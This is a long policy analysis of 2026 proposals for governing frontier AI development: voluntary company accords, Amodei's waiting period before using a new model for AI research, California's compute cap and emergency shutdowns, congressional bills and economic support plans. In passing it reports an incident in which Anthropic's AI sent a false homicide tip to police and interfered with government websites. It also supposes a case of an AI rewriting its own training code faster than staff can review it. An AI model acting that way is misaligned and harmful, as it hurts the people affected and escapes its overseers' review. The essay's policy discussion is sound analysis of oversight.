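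- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the controls and getting problems fixed

Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord adopts part of Amodei's first step, since every signatory accepts an outside evaluator, but none of its four commitments limits how fast a company develops AI.

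Suppose an auditor finds that a company's AI is changing its own training code faster than the staff can review the changes. The auditor tells the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes the problem. The committee could slow the work, hire more reviewers or decide that the existing checks are good enough. Directors who get this wrong may face angry shareholders, but the Accord gives no public official the power to overrule them.

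### Who sits on the industry's governing body?

Three weeks later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the leading companies were creating a "national self-governing structure" to oversee AI and its effects on society. The six companies that signed the Accord are each working on their own version. VandeHei and Allen describe no council with members and a rulebook, although the phrase suggests one.

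On safety, the nearest thing to a seat is therefore a place on a company's own board committee, which can direct only that company's staff. The companies have agreed to meet and set common standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. If xAI ignored a standard that the other five had adopted, they could do little more than complain. Each committee answers to its board, which answers to whoever owns or controls the company.

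Other industries have built stronger oversight bodies. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums, and a government regulator can shut the plant down. The AI companies have no common inspectorate and no regulator with comparable powers to hold them to their promises.

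The White House has become less comfortable with AI companies regulating themselves since it endorsed the Accord. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interfered with government websites. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, then declared that it was "not optional" for companies to report such incidents and repair the harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the group has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It also says that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release would, in effect, write the administration's current approach into law.

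By December the companies answered partly to the president. This arrangement has more public authority than a board committee, but the instruction rests on no new statute, so it is easy to withdraw and its limits are hard to know. A company that wanted to contest the December deadline, or a citizen who wanted it enforced, would have little law to cite.

### How long is a 14-day wait?

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation. Most concern risk assessments, audits and evaluators, though he would now let the authorities block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The new idea is to make developers wait about 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before they use it to improve the next one. This would give human researchers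 time to study the new model first, and a regulator could extend the wait.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version of the rule on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on improving later models, though it may use it for security and safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer nearly too inadequate for words. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop the car.

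Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait. If the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one does, 14 days with the old model achieve what 7 days with the new one would have:

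delay per generation = wait × (1 − 1/2)

14-day wait: 7 days × 6 generations = 42 days

60-day wait: 30 days × 6 generations = 180 days

90-day wait: 45 days × 6 generations = 270 days

Under these assumptions, even the longest wait would therefore cause a delay of about nine months, less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The delay would grow if each model were a bigger improvement on the last, and shrink if the training run took most of the time. Amodei calls the 14 days "a first small step", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen that period.

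Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready. That delays one model by at least six weeks, roughly the total delay the 14-day rule would cause over six generations in the example. The company says it used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

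### California's cap

The most detailed public alternative comes from California. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI laws, and on November 18 he released their report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". The agencies drew on four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and technical ways to regulate AI. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state's main new powers would be to set safety standards for every stage of development, order emergency shutdowns, and cap recursive self-improvement.

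Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could cap the share of computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research. With a 10 percent cap, a developer with 100,000 chips could let its agents run their own experiments on 10,000 of them. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, so the state would have figures to start from.

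A cap on research done by AI would still need to define which research counts. An engineer might ask a model for ten ideas, pick one, have the model write the code and then run the experiment on 5,000 chips. If that counts as human research, companies can avoid the cap by keeping a person nominally in charge, but if it counts as AI research, the cap could cover most of what a modern laboratory does. A waiting period is cruder but easier to check, because an inspector mostly needs to know when training ended and what the company then used the model for.

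The emergency power has tighter conditions. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could issue an emergency order only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, lift the order when the danger has passed, and investigate what happened.

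This is much clearer than the Accord about who may do what. But the usual objections to letting officials block a model are stronger here, because the shutdown would come before a judge heard the case. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate, and in 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill with audit and shutdown requirements similar to some he now supports. Several of the largest developers had strongly opposed that bill.

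Another difference from self-rule is that California would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A staff member of METR, the nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the work continues. Under the Accord, each company arranges its own auditor, which leaves that pressure in place.

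### Limits and bans in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than California in September, when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). By November, a growing number of members of Congress were calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Inspectors could look for recursive self-improvement while a model was being developed, whereas a developer might not know it had produced superintelligence until it tested the finished model. But inspectors would have the same trouble as California deciding how much help from AI is too much.

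The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released around the start of December, would regulate the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require developers to state and observe limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

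| Source of the limit | What it would limit | Who could enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing about speed | Each company's board | Signed, voluntary |
| Anthropic's own rule | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Anthropic | On trial |
| Amodei's principles | The same use, for about 60 to 90 days | A regulator, which could extend the wait | An outline for legislation |
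| California's report | Computing power for AI that does AI research | The state | Recommendations |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities, or what goes into development | CAISI | Discussion draft |

To limit growth in capabilities, CAISI would need a way to measure it. OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its base models, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls fairly smoothly as models improve. But a base model has not yet had the training that turns it into a useful agent. A developer could hold perplexity steady and still use that later training to make its agents far more capable, so a limit based on perplexity alone would be easy to satisfy without slowing down much.

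### Will the law arrive in time?

The best argument for letting AI developers govern themselves is that they can act quickly. Anthropic postponed its training run without asking a legislature, and it can start a waiting period on the day it finishes a model. Public bodies may have very little time to act. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that METR estimates the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic has doubled in a year, largely because AI is speeding up the work. Wiblin cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement could become possible as early as the summer of 2027. He thinks any measure to delay it has to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most.

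Nine months from early December is early September 2027. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in February, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in August 2028. Only the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. The president could also veto the bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The bill has one Republican sponsor, and by Lau and colleagues' numbers for the new Congress, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

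California could act sooner. Its legislature returns on December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations starting in January. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, which is too late on Wiblin's timetable. But under the state constitution, an urgent bill can take effect as soon as the governor signs it if two-thirds of each house agree. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses. Officials would still have to license auditors and define what they were capping. Companies could also challenge the law in court, which Wiblin considers a bigger risk than Congress overriding it.

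These deadlines depend on a forecast, and AI forecasts can be too early, as Altman's was on entry-level jobs. If full recursive self-improvement is five years away, legislators have time to write a careful law, and the case for letting companies set the pace in the meantime is much weaker. If it is nine months away, a voluntary wait may be the only limit in force when it matters, but then 14 days is far too short.

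The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks people in the San Francisco Bay Area have given up on legislation too early and are left trying to persuade the companies to pace themselves, which she calls "a terrible plan". Hashim and colleagues, who quote her, agree that Congress can move fast when it wants to, but they put more hope in the states.

### What companies may not agree among themselves

AI companies might break competition law if they agree with rivals to slow down, though a company can legally slow down on its own. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is dangerous. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided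 in favor of competition. In 1969 the government settled a case in which it had accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

The carmakers' case shows why agreements to go slowly draw legal scrutiny, since they can protect profits as easily as people. Common safety standards are usually lawful if they don't shut out competitors. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to limit how much they improve their models each year would be much riskier legally. In his September essay, Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could provide it by exempting a particular agreement or, more simply, by imposing the limit itself.

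Self-rule is therefore weakest when the prisoner's dilemma gives companies the most reason to break their promises, because evaluators can tell each company whether its rivals are keeping theirs but can't punish one that doesn't. In practice each developer will limit itself only as much as it can without its rivals doing the same. When some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even if OpenAI carried on, Amodei rejected the idea and said Anthropic could pace itself "without shooting itself in the foot", according to a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun.

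Developers can also quietly weaken their voluntary limits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are doing useful work with outside evaluators but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. That reason is understandable, but it was just as foreseeable in September. Anthropic also now has public shareholders, who may tolerate a six-week delay more readily than a six-month one.

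Amodei doesn't defend self-regulation as a permanent answer. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can add to. Biologists once used a voluntary limit temporarily. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied, met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss safeguards, and worked under government guidelines from 1976. The pause held for long enough partly because few of them had much money at stake and many depended on funding from the public body that wrote the guidelines.

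AI developers have far more to lose by waiting, and no comparable funder to enforce restraint. In January Anthropic will decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training its next model. Unless a legislature acts before then, no American law will give a public official a say in that decision.

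## What do the agendas leave out, and does uncertainty excuse it?

Amodei would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. The rule specifies when the wait starts and how long it lasts, which is unusual among the companies' 2026 proposals. The table compares eleven of these proposals with the definition of a concrete proposal and lists the burden each would place on the company that made it. A dash marks a part the company left open. The entries on OpenAI's April ideas follow the detailed summary in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* and the list in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*.

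| Instrument | Starting condition | Size | Who pays | Who administers | Cost to the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: public wealth fund | — | — | — | — | Reportedly 1 to 5% of its shares |
| OpenAI: higher taxes on capital and automated labor | — | — | Top earners and companies that profit from AI | — | Unknown without a rate |
| OpenAI: safety nets that expand automatically | — (thresholds not yet defined) | — | — | Existing benefit programs | None stated |
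| OpenAI: pilots of a four-day week | Becomes permanent if productivity holds up | 32 hours at full pay | Employers | Employers and unions | Small, as one employer among many |
| OpenAI: government test before release | Release of a highly capable model, level undefined | — | — | CAISI | Staff time, possible delay |
| Anthropic: investment accounts for all working-age adults | Now | — | Government, perhaps with shares from AI companies | Federal government | Only what it chooses to give |
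| Anthropic: wage insurance | About 5% unemployment | — | Government | — | None stated |
| Anthropic: longer unemployment benefits | About 10% unemployment | — | — | States | None stated |
| Anthropic: levy on AI use (not yet advocated) | Unemployment above historical peaks | — | AI companies or their customers | — | Unknown without a rate |
| Anthropic: outside evaluation, with a way to block unsafe models | Training above 10²⁵ operations, plus high revenue or research spending | A report every six months; fines with no rate | Developers, perhaps through a common fund | An unnamed agency | Evaluators' fees, possible fines and blocked releases |
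| Amodei: waiting period | A much more capable model finishes training | About 60 to 90 days | Developers, through delay | An unnamed regulator | Slower research after each such model |

The size column has the fewest entries, with only three. Two concern safety, and the third is the four-day week, the most complete of OpenAI's economic ideas. Employers other than OpenAI would bear nearly all of its cost.

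Some of the dashes are harmless. A permanent tax needs no trigger, because it can start on whatever date Congress writes into the law. OpenAI also said in April that it was not offering "a comprehensive or final set of recommendations". But none of these economic proposals specifies what a laid-off bookkeeper would receive or what OpenAI would pay toward it.

### Rates and eligibility

*Policy Analysis*, an unsigned critique of OpenAI's April paper, points out that the company favors higher corporate taxes without naming a rate. It mentions only that President Trump lowered the rate to 21 percent. OpenAI could have given readers a rough idea of the rate without predicting anything. By the Congressional Budget Office's estimates, each extra percentage point raises roughly $14 billion a year. To cover the $170 billion a year that support for 8.5 million more unemployed people would cost, the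 rate would have to rise by:

$170 billion ÷ $14 billion ≈ 12 percentage points

21 + 12 = 33 percent

That is a little below the 35 percent rate that applied until 2018. The true figure could be higher, because companies would move some profits abroad, or lower, if AI made companies much more profitable. Still, a senator who knows that the figure is probably near the old rate, and far below 80 percent, can start debating it.

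Eligibility matters as much as the rate. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects that OpenAI's suggestion of extra help for "industry-specific displacement" resembles the restrictive rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Under a similar rule for AI, the bookkeeper might have to show that she lost her job because of AI, which GovAI doubts anyone can reliably determine. Anthropic's longer unemployment benefits avoid this problem because they don't depend on why somebody was laid off.

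### People outside the United States

Both companies wrote mainly for Americans. Anthropic explains that it started with the United States because it has its headquarters there and people use Claude most there. It also cites an International Labour Organization figure that only 52 percent of people worldwide have any social protection, which leaves almost 4 billion with none. Anthropic urges governments to build payment and identity systems that could expand quickly, but does not suggest who would fund them in countries that can't afford them.

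Suppose a bank in Ohio replaces 1,000 call-center workers in Manila with AI from a company in San Francisco. The sale takes place in the United States, so an American levy on AI use would apply to it, and an American wealth fund would pay the revenue to Americans. The Philippines, where well over a million people do outsourced office work, would lose the wages and have no sale to tax.

Amodei comes closest to addressing this. He wants a coalition of democracies to coordinate economic support, because job crises can spread across borders. He doesn't specify a sum, and countries would have to meet the coalition's standards to join.

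### Harms that are already here

Khan notes that OpenAI's federal blueprint defines safety so narrowly that it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. She finds this defensible, because the definition covers the worst catastrophes, but also convenient. The omitted harms are the ones that create everyday compliance costs for a company that sells products. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework likewise limits developers' duties to four catastrophic risks.

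These harms are already happening. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated copies of his colleagues. OpenAI's April list includes an "AI trust stack" for checking where AI content came from. This might help a company detect such a call, but the proposal as listed doesn't require anyone to use it.

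Legislators already have a concrete rule on discrimination to study. Since 2023 New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law also gives employers wide discretion to decide that it doesn't cover their tools. A developer that knows how employers use its models could help a city close that loophole.

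Salvaggio thinks OpenAI's focus on future abundance helps it avoid questions about its present conduct. The company asks employers to respect labor rights while journalists and authors, who are workers too, are suing it. Amodei does address one present problem in his June essay. US agencies can buy personal data from brokers and analyze it in bulk, and he wants Congress to close that loophole.

### Competition, ownership and speed

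OpenAI admits in its April paper that the gains from AI could end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI". Its 20 ideas would tax some of those gains, share them, or change how AI companies govern themselves. None of them deals with mergers, exclusive contracts or market dominance, and neither does Anthropic's economic framework.

Amodei worries that AI companies could capture the state or come to resemble one, and mentions the East India Company. His remedies are regulation and internal checks such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust may restrain Anthropic's managers, but it doesn't give customers another company to buy from.

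A public wealth fund would change who receives the profits. Any change in who controls the companies would depend on the votes attached to the fund's shares, which the passage Noema quoted doesn't mention. Even with votes, a fund that held 5 percent of a company would lose whenever the founders and large investors voted together against it.

The proposals are also slow compared with the forecasts. Anthropic's economic framework covers only about the next year. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that another year or two of progress would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If Congress took two years to turn the June 2026 framework into law, AI would have advanced for a year beyond the period Anthropic planned for. The framework has a tier for much worse disruption, but Anthropic isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that tier.

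### Why wait before writing rules?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the motor car's worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

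Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why he thought binding rules were premature in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic supported transparency laws first, so that legislators could use the resulting evidence to write precise rules later. He says the company had seen the trouble with early rules in its own voluntary safety policy. He writes that when Anthropic commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, unimportant ones can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than Congress can revise a law.

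The history of regulation offers some support. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

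A defender can add that setting tax rates is a legislature's job, and that an exact number can mislead. Altman's $13,500 dividend, for example, depended on a guess that American companies and land would double in value within a decade.

This is a good defense of Anthropic's caution about safety rules in 2023, but a weaker defense of its caution about unemployment in 2026, because the dilemma concerns effects that nobody foresaw. The royal commission focused on dust because it did not foresee mass traffic deaths. Amodei, however, has forecast unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. He can fairly say he doesn't know which jobs will go, but he already knows that somebody would have to support the people who lost them.

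Control also gets harder the longer governments wait. Collingridge wanted them to prefer decisions they could easily correct, not to do nothing until the facts were in. That allows a rule with a number in it, provided the number is easy to change.

### A conditional proposal, written out

A conditional proposal has the form "if X is measured, do Y at rate Z", and someone can write one without knowing whether X will happen. Amodei makes proposals of roughly this kind for medicine. He doesn't know exactly how AI will speed up drug development, but he wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of tests on several animal species. That way, they can adopt the method as soon as it works.

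Anthropic could do the same for unemployment insurance, which it wants to extend automatically and uniformly across states. A full version might read as follows:

If a state's unemployment rate averages at least 6.5 percent over three months, the US Department of Labor declares an extension. The state's unemployment agency then pays 13 more weeks of benefits, at the same weekly amount, to anyone who has used up the regular 26. At 8 percent it pays 26 more weeks, and at 10 percent it pays 52. The extension ends once the average has stayed below 6 percent for three months. The federal government borrows to cover the first two years. After that, developers pay a 3 percent levy on their AI revenue, and general taxes cover the rest.

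The instrument is Anthropic's. The first two thresholds and the 13 weeks come from existing law, and the 3 percent comes from Amodei's token tax. The other numbers are only illustrations, though 52 extra weeks is fewer than the 73 that some states offered after the 2008 crisis. In 2010, with unemployment close to 10 percent, roughly 5 million people at a time drew extended benefits. At $385 a week, that many people would cost:

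5 million × $385 × 52 weeks ≈ $100 billion a year

The levy would raise $6 billion if developers earned $200 billion a year from AI, and $30 billion if they earned $1 trillion. Congress could change the rate without redesigning the program, so the proposal gives legislators a starting point and leaves the choice of rate to them. A company worried that proposing a single rate would steer the debate could publish revenue estimates for 1, 3 and 10 percent.

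A law can also set conditions that distinguish a temporary shock from a permanent fall in the demand for labor, which Anthropic describes as record unemployment "alongside an economy generating record output". Governments measure both unemployment and output, so the law could extend benefits when unemployment rises and output falls, and start permanent income support if unemployment stays above 10 percent for two years while output keeps growing.

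### What happens next?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a method for finding faults in such proposals in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Anyone with a policy writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives. The method can expose slogans without content, bad historical analogies, and policies that miss the main problem.

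Suppose the bookkeeper loses her job when unemployment is 4.2 percent and rising by half a point a month. Her regular benefits run out after six months. By then the three-month average is 6.7 percent, so she gets 13 more weeks, and in the ninth month the average passes 8 percent and she gets another 13. Those run out at the end of the first year, when the average is 9.7 percent. It passes 10 percent a month later, and the government publishes the figure the month after that. She goes about two months without income in the middle of a crisis the law was written for. One solution would be to keep paying anyone already on an extension while unemployment is still rising.

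Asking about incentives reveals other faults. Florida pays regular benefits for only 12 weeks when unemployment is low. If the federal government took over whenever regular benefits ended, other states could save money by cutting theirs to 12 weeks too, unless the law required every state to pay 26. A developer that sells AI as part of an office subscription could also avoid much of the levy by claiming that customers were paying mostly for the other software. These problems become visible only when somebody puts numbers to a phrase like "automatic and uniform".

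Both companies hope that displaced workers will move into care and education. The AI Futures Project would ask whether there are enough such jobs, and how soon AI and robots could do those too. American health care and social assistance employ about 23 million people, so taking in another 8.5 million would expand them by more than a third. Public money would pay for much of that growth, and neither company has said where that money would come from.

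The group applies the same test to liability law, which OpenAI's blueprint relies on. In *AI 2027*, a developer with a Chinese rival two months behind uses a possibly misaligned model inside the company to speed up its research. The threat of lawsuits might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it does little to prevent this internal use. The group accepts that liability could still help as part of a larger package.

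The group acknowledges that scenario scrutiny has drawbacks. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and its details can distract from the main point. The group thinks the biggest risk is that writers become too attached to one future, so a policy also has to work in others. Its own plan for delaying superintelligence, "AI 2040: Plan A", is already a test of this. The group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* why he has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

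### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, start from the same uncertainty but recommend preparing for many futures instead of working one out in detail. Under what they call radical optionality, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend heavily on being able to regulate well later. They would:

- require developers to report safety information to the government
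- protect whistleblowers, even when nobody has broken a law
- hire more AI experts than current rules require
- let agencies define which models a law covers, so that the definition can change quickly
- leave state laws in place until a federal replacement exists

These measures would place little burden on developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The public cost could be large, but they accept it, arguing that if transformative AI may arrive within a decade, even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless is worth the money. That argument is too broad, because it would justify almost any program with some chance of helping. It also gives a government no way to decide which program to staff first when experts are scarce.

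Winter and Bullock leave out broad emergency powers on purpose because governments can abuse them, and they cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. But a well-informed agency without the power to act has to wait for a legislature. They note that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so an option that requires a new law isn't worth much. Conditional rules, which they also recommend, solve part of this problem because Congress votes on them in advance.

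In July, Bullock (2026) restated the case for avoiding overregulation. By September, Amodei was asking for limits on the pace of development, which goes well beyond preparation. Winter and Bullock allow for such a change in their essay, accepting that substantive rules could become necessary once severe risks start to appear.

For jobs, keeping options open would mean modernizing the computers that pay unemployment benefits and having developers report how many tokens they sell. A government that wants to tax AI use in 2029 will need to have started measuring it before then. Anthropic asks for the modernization and for something close to the token reporting. These are among the best-supported parts of its economic framework because they would help in a mild recession as well as a severe one.

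### Which gaps does uncertainty excuse?

Anthropic has good reason not to choose yet between a basic income, a wealth fund and much larger investment accounts. The best choice depends on whether jobs come back and whether the profits stay with AI developers or pass to their customers. Uncertainty also excuses the lack of a numerical limit on recursive self-improvement, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

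Uncertainty only partly excuses leaving out tax rates. A company can't know what rate the country will need in 2030, but it can publish a formula and a range, and say what each rate would cost its shareholders. Outsiders would struggle to calculate that cost without the company's help.

Other gaps have little to do with uncertainty about the future. OpenAI could say today who should pay for a government safety test and define the thresholds for its safety nets. Both companies could say whether a Filipino call-center worker has any claim on the revenue from a levy on AI. These are choices about values and money, and they will be just as contestable once the facts are known.

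Fraud and discrimination are not uncertain either, but the companies have a different excuse for leaving them out of their safety plans. A law on catastrophic risks doesn't have to cover everything, and one that tried might never pass. That excuse holds as long as other laws deal with fraud and discrimination, so a company that relies on it should be careful not to support preemption broad enough to remove those laws.

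The omission of competition policy is harder to judge. Few people would trust a market leader to draft the rules for breaking up dominant companies, so it may be better for developers to propose nothing. But a developer could publish its exclusive contracts and its stakes in other AI companies so that antitrust officials can judge them for themselves.

The easiest gap to close is in Anthropic's framework. Its most severe tier begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks", and Anthropic could clarify which peak it means by naming the year.

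## Do the companies act on what they propose, and whom do the proposals serve?

A developer with complete proposals could still fail the public by writing the rules to suit itself or by opposing them once a legislature considered them. Critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of both.

### How an industry captures its regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often want regulation, and that governments as a rule design and run it for the industry's benefit. In one of his examples, Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A heavy truck damages the road equally in both cases, so the rule makes more sense as protection for railroads.

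Such rules survive because a few companies gain a lot from them at little cost to each other person. Suppose a rule on AI costs each of 340 million Americans 10 cents a year, and the money is split equally among five developers. Each developer gains $6.8 million a year, enough to pay a team of lobbyists, while few people would bother to write to a senator over 10 cents.

Lobbyists can influence policy without changing anyone's mind. In "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff describe lobbying as a gift of information and labor to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist but lack time and staff. A senator who receives a finished draft can do more about AI than she could alone, but may do less about subjects on which she gets no such help.

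Anthropic acted on its proposals in 2026 with a draft federal bill, which later leaked. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's June framework as a bill, so the company shared a draft with a few congressional offices already working on the subject.

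There is still little research on capture in AI policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way for the industry to gain influence, 13 named advocacy, and 10 named influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. Shaleen Khanal and colleagues have since argued that large technology companies influence how governments define problems as well as which solutions they consider. Neither study measures how often capture happens.

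The experts' main worry is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about Anthropic, that it wants strict rules its competitors can't afford. A company can profit from either outcome, so critics who allege capture need to specify which one they think the company is after.

### What a fixed cost does to a small competitor

Strict rules favor large companies when compliance costs everybody about the same. Suppose a law on testing and audits costs any developer $10 million a year:

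a developer with $50 million in revenue: $10 million ÷ $50 million = 20 percent

a developer with $50 billion in revenue: $10 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.02 percent

The law could easily put the small developer out of business, while the cost would be minor for the large one, which might even come out ahead. If the large developer took over the small one's customers and made a 20 percent profit on the $50 million they spend, it would earn back the $10 million.

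California's SB 53, the House's draft AI law and Anthropic's framework all use a revenue threshold of $500 million. A developer with $50 million in revenue is therefore exempt from the main duties and pays nothing, whereas without the threshold a $10 million cost would take 20 percent of its revenue. The heaviest burden falls on a company that has just crossed the threshold, for which the same cost is 2 percent of revenue.

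The threshold doesn't remove the advantage of size. A company just above it still pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the company with $50 billion. A developer with $499 million in revenue would also lose money if it crossed the threshold by selling $2 million more, so it might delay a product or sell itself to a larger rival.

Legislators could avoid this by dividing the cost in proportion to revenue. If two developers with revenues of $500 million and $50 billion shared a $20 million bill, the smaller would pay about $200,000 and the larger about $19.8 million, or about 0.04 percent of revenue each. Anthropic has suggested that the industry pay evaluators from a common fund, which could work this way, but the company hasn't said how it would divide the contributions.

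Anthropic's alternative threshold, $1 billion a year in research spending, could apply to a well-funded challenger with almost no sales, though $10 million would be at most 1 percent of that challenger's research budget. On these numbers, the thresholds are a good answer to the charge that such rules would crush startups. They are a weaker answer when the charge is about the few companies that might soon compete with Anthropic, the rivals it has most reason to worry about.

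### What the companies did when legislatures acted

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it and lobbied for a veto | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Did not endorse it; asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules | Endorsed it shortly before the final vote |
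| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed the revised version | Criticized an early version, later supported the law |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Treated it as a model for federal law | Supported it |
| EU AI Act | Lobbied to soften it, later signed the code of practice | Signed the code of practice |

Salvaggio accuses OpenAI of proposing in 2026 policies it had helped defeat in 2024. California's SB 1047 called for outside audits of frontier models, incident reports, safety protocols, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. OpenAI's April paper proposed auditing, incident reporting and wider access to AI. Altman had also asked the US Senate for similar risk management before OpenAI opposed the California bill.

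Salvaggio himself offers a more sympathetic reading, that OpenAI objected to a state regulating these matters or to the details of SB 1047. OpenAI did argue in 2024 that frontier safety was a job for the federal government. The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down, which goes beyond the proposals he compares it with. But OpenAI endorsed four California bills in September 2026, which suggests that its objection to state laws was not a fixed principle.

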